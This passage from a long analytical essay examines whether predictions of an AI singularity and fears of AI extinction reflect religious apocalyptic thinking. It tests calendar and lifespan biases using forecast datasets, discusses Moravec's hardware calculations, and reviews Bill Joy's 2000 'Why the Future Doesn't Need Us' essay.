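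According to *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026), two Anthropic employees then publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, said that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone, and put the odds above 10%. Samuel Marks added that the people closest to the technology are the most alarmed. Someone who leaves a well-paid job to criticise it is probably sincere, which answers the accusation of salesmanship. But sincere colleagues can share the same mistake, so we also need to know how anyone arrived at 10%. Gilman agrees with a critic who thought Hubinger's number had no basis.

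Wishful thinking also doesn't easily explain a fear, since hardly anyone wants a machine to exterminate them. Yudkowsky's belief even moved away from what he wished for when he stopped trying to hasten the singularity and began warning about it. A critic can reply that people also wish to be important, and that few roles are grander than saving the world. Gilman suggests as much when he says that the heads of AI companies cast themselves "at least as prophets". This suspicion is reasonable, but it applies equally to firefighters, who are usually right that there is a fire.

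### Which predictions to count

*The AI Apocalypse* places the fear of superintelligence alongside a list of dates that people have predicted for the apocalypse. Many such dates have passed without the world ending. Most of us would dismiss a stranger on the street who predicted the end of the world for the same reason, without checking his calculations.

Every prediction belongs to many groups of predictions with different track records, so the choice of group largely determines how likely the prediction seems. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. The singularity belongs both with predictions of a transformed world, like William Miller's, and with predictions of new technology, like human flight.

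Suppose, using invented numbers, that history contains 40 predictions of a total transformation of the world, none of which came true, and 20 predictions of a major technological change, 12 of which did. A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the probability that the next prediction will come true. It divides the number of successes plus one by the total plus two, so that a run of failures never gives a probability of zero.

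| Reference class | Predictions | Came true | Estimate for the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total transformations | 40 | 0 | 1/42, or about 2% |
| Major technological changes | 20 | 12 | 13/22, or about 59% |

Before considering anything about computers, someone who gives the two classes equal weight gets about 31%. Putting 90% of the weight on transformations gives 8%, and putting 90% on technology gives 53%.

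Evidence about computers helps, but it doesn't remove the disagreement quickly. Suppose we learn something that is 20 times as likely if the prediction is true as if it is false. The person who started at 2% should now be at about 33%, and the person who started at 59% should be at about 97%.

The classes are also biased, because their usual names define them by outcome. "Failed apocalypses" includes only predictions that failed, and "major technological transitions" includes only transitions that happened. A fair class would have to contain predictions chosen before anyone knew how they turned out.

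Counting failed predictions is an especially poor guide to human extinction. If an earlier prediction of extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to count it, so anyone who counts will find that every such prediction has failed. These failures are therefore much weaker evidence against extinction than against the return of Christ, which many people would have been alive to notice. They are not evidence for extinction either.

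It is more useful to ask why the earlier predictions failed and whether the same cause is present now. Miller's prediction failed because the Bible doesn't give dates for future events, so we can learn very little about machines from his failure. O'Sullivan has more relevant cases. He notes that since the middle of the twentieth century, researchers have repeatedly promised human-level AI within a couple of decades, and the date has kept slipping. These predictions were about the same technology, and they presumably failed because the researchers underestimated how hard the job was, a mistake people could still be making.

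This counts against confidence in any particular date, but much less against the machine ever arriving, because people also failed to fly for centuries before they succeeded. O'Sullivan suggests that the predicted arrival stays five to twenty years away because that is near enough to justify investment and far enough away to avoid accountability. That may explain why companies like this window, but it doesn't show whether the machine will arrive within it this time.

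Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, gave Gilman another reason for doubt. He argued that a singularity is visible only in retrospect. His example was language, which no early human predicted would reorganise society. Every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment just before take-off, so the AI singularity will always seem about to happen.

Kelly is right about the curve, for the same reason that Hillis's charts all seemed to shoot up at the turn of the century. But Kelly's example of language supports the other side. Language did reorganise human life, and if people living through such a change can't see it, our not seeing one doesn't show that we are safe from it.

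Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, wrote the fullest recent attack on these ideas, *More Everything Forever* (2025). Henry Farrell, a political scientist, reviewed it that June in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, and reposted the review in October 2026 as *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*. Farrell himself compares these ideas to alchemy. The Holy Roman Emperor Rudolf II squandered his realm's money on the search for the Philosopher's Stone, which alchemists thought would bring riches and eternal life.

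Alchemy is a good comparison because it weakens both sides' arguments. In the twentieth century, physicists learned to turn other elements into gold, though they used particle accelerators rather than the philosopher's stone and made only minute quantities at enormous expense. So one part of an ancient fantasy turned out to be physically possible, but the parts people had wanted most, wealth and eternal life, did not follow from it.

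### Nuclear war

Nuclear war is the obvious test for any argument that dismisses a danger because of how it sounds. People have described it in the language of Revelation since 1945, and Lindsey thought the prophets' fire and brimstone *were* nuclear weapons. Suppose someone had applied the four steps during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. They would have noted that the predicted disaster was imminent and would end the world as people knew it, that many of those who feared it were the kind of people who always fear the end, and that every earlier prediction of the end had failed, including every prediction of a nuclear war between the superpowers. They would have concluded that there was little to worry about.

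This would have been terrible advice. Hughes calls the anxiety of 1962 "entirely warranted", and the reasons for it had nothing to do with whether a nuclear war sounds like the Last Judgement. Two hostile governments had nuclear bombs, one of them had already destroyed two cities with them, and neither could be sure what the other would do next.

A defender of the argument could answer that nuclear war lacks the structure of the Rapture, because nobody expects to gain a glorified body from it. That is true, but nobody expects to gain one from a superintelligence that kills everyone either. If this difference exempts nuclear war from the argument, it also exempts the danger of AI killing everyone.

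In another chapter of the same book, the biologist Christopher Wills describes a purely natural example, the asteroid that struck near the Yucatán peninsula about 65 million years ago. It burned the forests of North America, raised a wave 300 metres high, and threw up dust that blocked out the sun for months. These events really happened, even though a description of them reads like ancient prophecy.

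The comparison with nuclear weapons is limited because nobody in 1962 doubted that a hydrogen bomb would explode, while people still dispute whether and when anyone will build a superintelligence, what goals it would have, and whether its makers could control it. Nuclear war shows that an apocalyptic story can describe a real danger, but it gives no independent reason to think that the story about superintelligence does.

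Nuclear physics also came with promises of salvation. David Brin's list of failed dreamers includes the enthusiasts who expected nuclear power to make energy too cheap to meter. That dream faded, but nuclear weapons still exist, and dismissing them because the promises were silly would have been a serious mistake.

### The argument applied to each claim

The argument applies most strongly to the promise of salvation, where the resemblance to religion is closest and the wish to believe is strongest. According to the review *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation* (2025), Becker calls the whole outlook "the religion of technological salvation" and aims mainly at this promise. Farrell reports that the book opens with Yudkowsky's hopes for perfect health, immortality, and a future in which mansions with robot servants for everyone are the least we should imagine. Becker answers that the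 dreamers ignore physical limits, and that admitting those limits would force us to face political problems they would rather wish away.

Anyone who believes in uploading mainly because Kurzweil or Moravec sounded confident has reason to be less confident after reading such criticism. People have wanted to live forever throughout recorded history, and have accepted very bad arguments that they could. But according to Farrell, Becker's book is about the *idea* of AI and covers little about AI as a working technology. It can show why people find immortality attractive, but neuroscientists would have to show whether anyone can copy a brain.

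The claim that the singularity will arrive early holds up better against the comparison with religion. A forecaster's hope of being rescued from death is a reason to check the forecast, but not to ignore the measurements behind it, such as computer speed, which don't depend on the forecaster's motives.

The argument as it stands mostly doesn't apply to the claim that AI is dangerous, because that claim promises nobody eternal life. Critics in 2026 therefore reworked the argument. Kelly told Gilman that there was "something to 'the rapture of the nerds'", because people talk as if AI will either make us immortal or kill us all, with "nothing in between". He calls himself a "protopian", meaning that he expects life to improve slowly and unevenly, with each improvement causing new problems. Gilman borrows a phrase from the political philosopher Eric Voegelin, who accused Marxists and fascists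 of trying to "immanentize the eschaton", or bring the final verdict of history into the present world. Gilman thinks the AI companies are doing the same, whether they promise abundance or warn of extinction.

Kelly is right that many people talk as if superintelligence could end in only two ways, when it might be useful, dangerous and disappointing at once. But Gilman also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as giving a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". That leaves 75% for everything else, including the muddled futures Kelly expects. Amodei's estimate could be badly wrong, but it doesn't assume that heaven and hell are the only outcomes.

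Gilman's comparison fits predictions of abundance better than predictions of extinction. A last judgement separates the saved from the damned, and the faithful look forward to it. A machine that killed everybody would kill the believers too, so they would have no salvation to look forward to.

Others reply that these beliefs do not all belong together. The philosopher Émile Torres groups transhumanism, effective altruism and several related movements under the acronym TESCREAL, and calls the group a "new, secular religion" in which people build heaven for themselves. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these views as holding them all. Effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can with their time and money, often worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism. Stross had similarly distinguished Vinge's original idea from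 what other writers later added to it.

O'Sullivan's strongest point about danger doesn't depend on the comparison with religion. He argues that attention to a hypothetical catastrophe takes money and political effort away from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose every movement an algorithm directs. Whether this argument succeeds depends partly on how likely the catastrophe is, but his essay mostly treats the catastrophe as a story that serves the powerful. He compared the early theory of superintelligence to medieval theology, "brilliant and intricate" but cut off from real AI systems. Yet he conceded that the theory had clarified questions of control and long-term risk that later informed more grounded work on policy and safety.

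### Hughes's correction

Hughes took a position between the people who make the comparison in order to dismiss the subject and the people who resent it. He thought that millennial feelings are bound to accompany any discussion of catastrophe or utopia, and that they distort judgement without making the subject unreal. His remedy was a kind of cognitive therapy, informed by history, in which people check their own thinking for four errors:

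- **Utopian optimism:** assuming that events must lead to a wonderful outcome.
- **Apocalyptic pessimism:** assuming that they must lead to a terrible one.
- **Fatalism:** believing that nothing anyone does will make a difference.
- **Messianism:** believing that one person, group or project has a unique part to play in saving the world.

Each attitude on the list can be correct in a particular case. There was good reason for pessimism in 1962, and fatalism would be accurate if colliding neutron stars sent a burst of gamma rays at the earth. People can therefore use the list to decide where to look for evidence they may have ignored, but not to determine whether they are wrong.

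It also doesn't tell them which way to correct. Hughes argued that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, apocalyptic fears about bioterrorism helped to draw American attention away from natural epidemics, which he thought were more likely and more deadly. He then wondered whether people had too little apocalyptic anxiety about epidemics. Both suggestions look sensible after the pandemic of 2020, but he reached them by comparing the dangers and could not have reached them from the four errors alone.

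Hughes's favourite example of a success was Y2K, where he thought apocalyptic energy had produced useful work, though he allowed that the work's size and cost may not have been ideal. He probably gave that energy too much credit, since company boards also had reason to fear lawsuits.

His warning about politics has held up better. He thought all four errors lead people to underrate collective action, and that those who give up on ordinary politics may come to accept authoritarian leaders or violence. They also start to sort everyone into friends and enemies of the event they expect. He later called Yudkowsky's institute messianic because its few researchers hoped to protect humanity by building a friendly superintelligence themselves. The label seems to fit the plan, but the danger could be real even if the institute was the wrong group to deal with it or chose the wrong way to do so.

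Fatalism is the error to look for in the statements of 2026. Marks explained that his colleagues keep building what alarms them because a rival would build it if they stopped. O'Sullivan calls this kind of inevitability "manufactured". Competition between companies is real, and Vinge predicted in 1993 that it would defeat any ban, but competitors in other dangerous trades have accepted common rules. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, told Gilman that the unnamed head of an AI laboratory believed governments would not act before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and regarded such a disaster as the best outcome available. This is very close to Lindsey's belief that things must get much worse before help arrives, but the help here is regulation, which people can ask for without waiting for a disaster.

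## Whether predicted dates were shaped by the calendar or by hope

Predictions made in the 1990s about the date of the singularity could have been biased in two ways. Forecasters may have favoured dates near 2000 because the year was close and felt important. Many also wanted to live to see the singularity, which may have led them to choose dates within their own lifetimes. Critics often conflate these possible biases, but the first would make predictions cluster around the same year, while the second would make them vary with the forecaster's age.

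### What the forecasters wrote

Hans Moravec opened *Mind Children* with a date, which Kirkus Reviews (1988) quoted in the first line of its review. Two years later, Ray Kurzweil predicted a range of dates for a machine to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In an extract from Kurzweil Technologies, he adds that if he is right, Turing's forecast of fifty years was too short by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4, which he considers not bad for such a long-range forecast.

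Daniel Clemmensen expected a superintelligence to emerge from people working with software on the internet. In *Paths to the Singularity* (1996), he said only that this would happen "at some point in the near future", but Broderick's *Excerpts from The Spike* (2001) quotes him as later giving it ten years. Nick Bostrom gave a longer range in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). Kurzweil's best-known date, 2029, goes back to *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), according to the publisher's note in Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer*.

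| Forecaster | Event | Wording or date | Years after 2000 | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Robots with human intelligence | "common within fifty years" | 38 | 50 |
| Kurzweil, 1990 | A machine passes the Turing test | "sometime between 2020 and 2070" | 20 to 70 | 30 to 80 |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | Surprised if "before 2005 or after 2030" | 5 to 30 | 12 to 37 |
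| Clemmensen, after his 1996 paper | Superintelligence on the internet | "before 1 May, 2006" | Up to 6 | Up to 10 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superhuman AI | "within the first third of the next century" | Up to 33 | Up to 35 |
| Yudkowsky, March 1999 | AI that improves itself to superintelligence | 2020 as the most realistic date | 20 | 21 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Computers with human-level intelligence | By 2029 | 29 | 30 |
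| Moravec, December 1999 | A mobile robot with a human intellect | "By 2040" | 40 | 41 |
| Broderick, 2001 | The "Spike", his name for the singularity | "in much less than a century" | Under 100 | Under 100 |

Yudkowsky once explained how he had arrived at an earlier range of 2005 to 2020. His real guess was 2008 to 2015, and he moved both ends outward until the singularity seemed unlikely to fall outside them. Adding three years on one side and five on the other leaves very little margin for error when predicting an event nobody has ever seen, but he didn't use the year 2000 to set the range.

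None of these forecasts is for 2000, or for 2001, the strict start of the new millennium. Some would be if the turn of the millennium had shaped them. Clemmensen's date came closest, and he reached it by adding ten years to the date on his paper.

A stricter test is whether the predicted waits shortened as 2000 approached. Someone fixed on that year would have predicted a wait of twelve years in 1988, seven in 1993 and one in 1999. The waits in the table do not follow this pattern, and a larger collection of predictions gives the same result. Yudkowsky's institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), commissioned two researchers to search the literature for predictions about AI, and the research project AI Impacts cleaned up their list. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that people writing before and after 2000 expected human-level AI after similar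 waits. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the length of the wait was 0.13, whereas a fixed date would make it strongly negative. However, most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so this test could miss a small effect.

A believer in the calendar effect could reply that by the 1990s it was too late to predict a superintelligence for 2000, and that round years attract people more when they are far off. There is some support for this. Good expected his ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and Turing's fifty years from 1950 also end in 2000, though he may just have liked a round number of years. One reader commenting on Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions* (2012), a blog post about the same collection, redrew the chart and thought the early forecasts followed a "robots by 2000" theory. Hardly any forecasts appeared between about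 1978 and 1994, and the later ones mostly pointed to 2015 or beyond. Another reader objected that there were too few points for such clusters to be reliable.

A few forecasters may have been drawn to the year 2000, but mainly ones writing decades earlier, when hardly anyone connected the date with software faults. Vinge used the turn of the millennium in his dating once, in the novel *Marooned in Realtime*, where a plague war breaks out at that point. Broderick explains that Vinge needed the war to postpone the singularity by two centuries and leave room for a plot.

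### How Moravec calculated his dates

Some forecasters showed how they arrived at their dates. Moravec's December 1999 article *Rise of the Robots* begins with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye.

1. The retina looks for edges and movement in about a million small regions of the image, ten times a second. That makes ten million detections a second.
2. An efficient robot vision program needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, so it would take a billion instructions a second to match the retina.
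3. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing tissue. Matching it would take, in round numbers, 100 trillion instructions a second.
4. A typical personal computer of 1999 was at least a million times too slow.

Computers had to become a million times faster, which takes about twenty doublings. Moravec reported that the computing power available at a given price had doubled every two years until 1980, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every year in the 1990s. Counting from 1999, twenty doublings would end in 2039 at the slowest rate, 2029 at the middle rate and 2019 at the fastest. He wrote that the gap would take 30 or 40 years to close "at the present pace", but at the rate he gave for the 1990s it would take only 20.

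The calculation assumes that the rest of the brain does the same kind of work as the retina. Moravec (1998) tried to check this in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* against Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chess chips did about a thirtieth of the work he had estimated for a whole brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But Moravec would presumably have found a tenth or a hundredth plausible too, so the check is weak. He also assumed that programmers would know how to use the hardware once they had it.

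Moravec had made a similar calculation as a student. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), he also found machines up to a million times too slow, but thought engineers could close the gap in ten years and reach human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". In little more than twenty years, his date moved later by about half a century. The calendar and his life expectancy had not changed, so they can't explain the move. He had become much less hopeful about how soon researchers would get machines that were fast enough, and by 1998 he was arguing that nobody would waste a supercomputer on imitating one person until the hardware cost about $1,000.

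### The Maes-Garreau law

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her male colleagues expected to be able to upload their minds just before they were likely to die. For a 1993 talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", she collected public predictions of when uploading would be possible and compared them with the years in which the forecasters would turn seventy. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the years matched in every case.

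Kevin Kelly, the *Wired* editor, tells this story in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a post on his site The Technium. The journalist Joel Garreau had noticed a similar hope about other technologies. Kelly defined the Maes-Garreau point as the latest date at which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. The Maes-Garreau law is that most favourable predictions about future technology fall on or before that date.

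The evidence was thin. Maes did not keep her data, so Kelly collected predictions of the singularity himself. In half of them, the forecaster would live to see it, assuming that everyone lives to 100. His entries were also open to question, since he listed Yudkowsky's prediction as 2005, which was only the early end of a range.

Kelly's law is also much weaker than the pattern Maes described. She found that predicted dates clustered near the end of the predictor's life, while Kelly's law counts any date before death. A 25-year-old who expects uploading in ten years fits the law, but that date falls decades before their likely death, so it gives no sign that they chose it out of fear.

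In the table, the dates from Kurzweil and Vinge look suspicious, since Kurzweil, born in 1948, turns 81 in 2029 and Vinge would have been about 85 at the end of his range. But Moravec, also born in 1948, would have to live past 90 to see his robots, while Yudkowsky would have been only 40 in 2020 and Bostrom turns 60 in 2033. Nearly all the forecasters satisfy Kelly's law if we grant his hundred-year lifespan, but so would almost any group of people between 20 and 50 who made forecasts for the next forty years, whatever their motives.

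Kelly suggested that because technology changes so quickly, people find it hard to imagine the world after their own death, so they place whatever they can imagine within their lifetimes. Hope of being saved would produce the same dates, so we can't tell from a chart of dates which explanation is right.

### Testing the law

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the stricter version. They used the institute's collection of 257 predictions since 1950, 95 of which gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year. He used the midpoint if someone gave a range, the named year if someone gave it a 50% chance, and the median answer for a survey. He did not adjust the dates for partial AI or superintelligence, since there were about as many predictions of each.

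They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy in 55 cases, though their paper does not explain how. The predicted year fell within five years of the forecaster's expected year of death in only 12 of the 55, or 22%. An earlier count in *AI timeline predictions* had found 6 of 37.

Twelve of 55, or 22%, is only slightly more than an even spread would give. If the gaps were spread evenly over thirty years on either side of death, an eleven-year band would contain 11 out of every 61, or 18%, which is about ten of the 55. The even spread is only an illustration, but a strong tendency to predict the last possible moment should have put far more than twelve in the band.

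AI Impacts tested whether predicted dates depended on the forecaster's age. If people simply predicted the year of their own death, a 30-year-old would expect to wait about fifty years and a 60-year-old about twenty. AI Impacts first cut the collection from 95 predictions to 65, removing duplicates, survey summaries and most repeat predictions by the same person. The correlation between age and waiting time was −0.017, which is practically zero.

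These tests are evidence against the law for predictions of human-level AI. But human-level AI would not by itself save anyone from death, as AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out. Uploading or the singularity might, so the bias could still affect predictions of those. Maes's lost chart was about uploading. The Christian Science Monitor's 1999 review *'Human' machines* reports that Kurzweil expected people to download their brains by the 2030s, when he would be in his eighties. One man's prediction can't establish a pattern, however, and nobody has repeated Maes's survey with data that others can check.

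Forecasters did have death in mind. Clemmensen argued for hurrying because everyone who died during a delay would miss the benefits of a good superintelligence. That gave him a motive for wanting an early date, and the date he predicted was very early, but he also made an argument about software.

### Always about twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala did find a different pattern, in which about a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years in the future, no matter when people made them. The usual explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but far enough away that the forecaster will retire before anyone can prove the prediction wrong. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern, so the newer ones might share their mistakes.

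Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that this was a mistake. The spreadsheet had no column for expertise, and they had apparently used one that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority. As a result, Moravec, Kurzweil, Good and others were counted in both groups. Armstrong then reclassified the forecasters by occupation.

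| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI after more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The cluster remains in three of the four groups, but the groups differ a good deal. People who had chosen to work on general AI were among the most optimistic, perhaps because they knew more or because only optimists choose such work. AI Impacts also found that surveys tend to give dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people, probably because people with surprising forecasts are more eager to publish them. Hope could therefore affect the dates we read by influencing who enters the field and who speaks up, even if it doesn't distort anyone's calculation.

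Forecasters can keep predicting the same wait for decades without being irrational. Suppose an invention has a 4% chance of arriving in any given year, however long people have already waited. The average remaining wait is 25 years in 1960 and still 25 years in 2000. A forecaster who says "about 25 years" on both occasions has made no mistake, but it would be a mistake to promise the invention *by* 1985. In *Update on all the AI predictions* (Grace, 2015), Grace judged the complaints about lifespans and twenty-year waits to be weak. Her better reasons for distrust were that most forecasters seemed to be reporting a gut feeling and that they used "human-level AI" for different events, from a near-perfect replica of a person to software that does a job more cheaply.

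### When a date passes

Nichols had complained in 2001 that the singularity's date, unlike Y2K's, could always change. Kelly's point that the singularity always seems about to happen comes from *The Singularity Is Always Near*, on The Technium, where he concluded that it "never comes". The journalist Kevin Drum had extended one of Kurzweil's charts of historical change, which stopped thirty years before the present. The extended chart put the singularity at about the time Drum was drawing the extension.

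The objection applies to anyone who reads a date off the steep end of a chart, as Hillis did, but not to Moravec's method, which estimates when a rising line will cross a fixed level. If a dollar doubles every year, it passes a million dollars in the twentieth year, whether we draw the chart in the fifth year or the fifteenth. But it's hard to know which level matters. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil placed the singularity in 2045, when he expected the hardware produced to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts couldn't see why he set the level so high, when the changes he predicted for the early 2030s would already be so disruptive.

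Some believers explained after the fact why a singularity had not happened. In June 1999 Raymond Van De Walker told the Extropians' list that some trend lines had bent in the 1980s, "sparing us from a singularity in the '90s". This could be an honest report of new data or an excuse. To know which, we would need a forecast from the 1970s that named those trends.

Vinge took more care to give specific years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years, and Vinge did not want to be accused of making a prediction that would always be thirty years away. Kurzweil has also kept to 2029 since 1999. He once joked in a column for librarians that by the time readers find fault with a futurist's forecasts, it is "too late for them to ask for their money back", but he then reviewed how his own predictions were doing.

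Forecasters should revise a predicted date when they learn something new. But if they can foresee that they will postpone it again next year, they should postpone it now, so an honest series of revisions ought to move the date earlier as well as later. Moravec's revisions mostly moved his date later, from the 1980s to 2040.

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is the standard account of how believers react to a failed date. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, told her followers that a great flood would come in December and that flying saucers would rescue them. The psychologists and their assistants secretly joined the group. They reported that when neither the flood nor the saucers came, committed members believed more firmly than before and began to seek converts, because winning others over eased the discomfort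 of having been wrong.

Thomas Kelly disputed this in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), after reading newly unsealed papers from the study. He found that the group had been seeking converts well before the date and that its members soon gave up the belief. He also found that the observers had interfered by inventing psychic messages, and that Riecken had posed as a spiritual authority. If he is right, the most famous evidence that failure strengthens belief doesn't support that claim, and critics can't use it to predict that singularity believers will keep believing whatever happens. The Y2K doomsayers' reactions ranged from Best's full admission of error to Hyatt's insistence that things were far from over.

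### The forecasts in December 2026

AI systems can now do some kinds of intellectual work better than almost anyone, but none far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. By that standard, several of the old forecasts have already failed.

| Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Clemmensen: before May 2006 | Failed |
| Moravec: person-sized robots doing simple chores by 2010 | Failed |
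| The "2014 Club": 13 May 2014 | Failed |
| Yudkowsky: 2020 as the most realistic date | Too early by at least six years |
| Vinge: within thirty years of 1993 | Failed in 2023 |
| Vinge: between 2005 and 2030 | Open for four more years |
| Kurzweil: human-level computers by 2029 | Open |
| Bostrom: superhuman AI by about 2033 | Open |
| Moravec: robots with human intellects by 2040 | Open |

Broderick describes a 1995 lecture in which Vinge mentioned, with a smile, a group of enthusiasts called the 2014 Club. The table has two rows for Vinge because he wrote both that superhuman intelligence would come within thirty years and that he would be surprised if it came after 2030. He died in 2024, after the first date had passed and before the second.

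The open forecasts look much less eccentric than they did in 2000. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. The update moved the group's dates sharply earlier. The group had revised its dates publicly before, and in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* it complained that newspapers had misreported an earlier change, which one headline described as a delay.

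Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of recent forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and the general public underestimated progress the most, but AI experts underestimated it too. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. If wishful thinking dominated AI forecasts, they should have predicted advances too early, but by Todd's count most predicted them too late. Only company leaders, who profit from excitement, were slightly too optimistic. However, forecasts over 18 months are a poor test of forecasts over forty years, and different people made them.

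Armstrong and Sotala suggested that one reason such forecasts can be either too early or too late is that people are fairly good at predicting what steady work will achieve but bad at predicting insights. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. In 2012 they thought it was probably not about to be solved, because it had been open for so long. A proof was found with AI in November 2026.

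If a superintelligence arrives by 2030, Vinge's date will have been right, but that won't show that his reasoning was sound. The forecasts in the first table cover most of the years from 2005 to 2070, so at least one was always likely to come close. Vinge also thought that linking people to computers would be a much easier route than building AI alone, but most recent progress has come from AI. He was right to rely on hardware growth and to expect many false starts in software. In a later talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, he listed signs that would suggest he had been wrong. One was that writing software would remain a job for software engineers, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

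Moravec's reasons have a similarly mixed record. He expected robots to progress from the mind of a lizard to those of a mouse, a monkey and finally a person, and to do housework along the way, but AI learned to prove theorems before it could reliably tidy a room. He also predicted that programs would learn most of what they know from examples, and that big computers would process huge training sets and pass on the results to cheaper machines. That is close to how companies build AI today, and is a good reason to take his forecast seriously even if 2040 turns out to be wrong.

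## How the millennium affected the credibility of early AI warnings

Moravec published his date of 2040 in December 1999, when readers were also getting Y2K warnings, end-time prophecies and a lot of New Year journalism. Any of these could have changed how seriously they took him, even if his arithmetic was good.

The millennium may have brought early warnings about AI more attention, or persuaded people of a greater danger, than the arguments justified. It may also have discredited the warnings by associating them with cults and Y2K, so that they got too little attention. Nobody can measure exactly how much attention or concern an argument deserves, but each effect should have left evidence. If the millennium boosted the warnings, interest should have peaked around New Year 2000 and then faded while the arguments stayed the same, and some worried people should have given the date as a reason.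 If it discredited them, some critics should have cited cults or Y2K, and the same warning should have been better received from someone with no link to either.

Both effects could happen at once in different audiences. Suppose, for illustration, that the arguments justify a 5% estimate of the chance of disaster. If 100 enthusiasts put it at 30% and 600 professors put it at 1%, the average for all 700 is about 5%, even though every individual estimate is wrong.

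### Bill Joy's essay

The warning that drew the most attention came ten weeks after the date had passed. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. As Markoff (2000) summarised it for *The New York Times*, the 20,000-word essay argued roughly as follows:

1. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics may all produce things that copy themselves, so an accident or an attack could keep spreading after it began.
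2. Using them takes knowledge, but not large facilities or rare materials. A small group or a single person could do enormous harm.
3. Companies drive most of the research, which makes it harder to control than technologies that the military developed.
4. The only realistic course is "relinquishment", which means giving up some kinds of research altogether, as the United States had given up developing biological weapons.

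Superintelligence is only part of this. Joy feared robots that might compete with people for resources. *Joy, to the World*, Virginia Postrel's hostile reply in Reason, traces the idea to Moravec, who had in mind the marsupials that placental mammals wiped out in the Americas. Postrel notes that Joy soon moved on to engineered plagues, and the second step suits a plague much better than a superintelligence, which has so far looked like a project for companies with enormous data centres.

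The press took up the essay at once. In the *Washington Post* article *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction*, Garreau (2000) reported that Joy thought new technologies could cause "something like extinction" within two generations. Joy said he wanted the warning to recall Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. The presenter of *Good Morning America* then introduced Joy by saying that people were comparing the article to Einstein's letter, but did not mention that the comparison was Joy's own, as Postrel notes. Karin (2000), who directed a supercomputing partnership, also mentions a CNN segment and several forums at the Aspen Institute.

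*Wired* printed ten pages of replies in July. *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a message to the Extropians' list from an unidentified member, counted 85 replies. The member had expected readers to attack Joy "as we have done here", and was disappointed that most approved. Even Kurzweil agreed that people should give up some narrow kinds of research, though he thought that banning whole fields would drive them underground. Because editors choose which letters to print, the replies may not represent readers as a whole, but they show that a warning about intelligent machines could get a respectful hearing six months after Y2K.

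### Whether the year 2000 helped

Joy began to worry after reading Kurzweil's book, according to Reason, and he did not cite the turn of the millennium as a reason for concern. Garreau reports that he took seriously the prospect that computers might be a million times more powerful by 2030. This was an ordinary projection of hardware, at one of the growth rates Moravec had used. Joy did write that "we are being propelled into this new century with no plan", but his argument did not depend on the date.

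The timing also counts against the idea that dread of the millennium inflated interest in the warnings, since that interest should then have faded in January 2000. Instead, the burst of coverage came in March, and Joy, Kurzweil, Moravec and Douglas Hofstadter took part in a symposium at Stanford in April. Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* called it the best academic debate on machine intelligence in years. In August, Joy (2000) told French newspaper readers in *Gare aux robots cinglés* that he had recently spoken at a conference on future technologies sponsored by the US Department of Defense.

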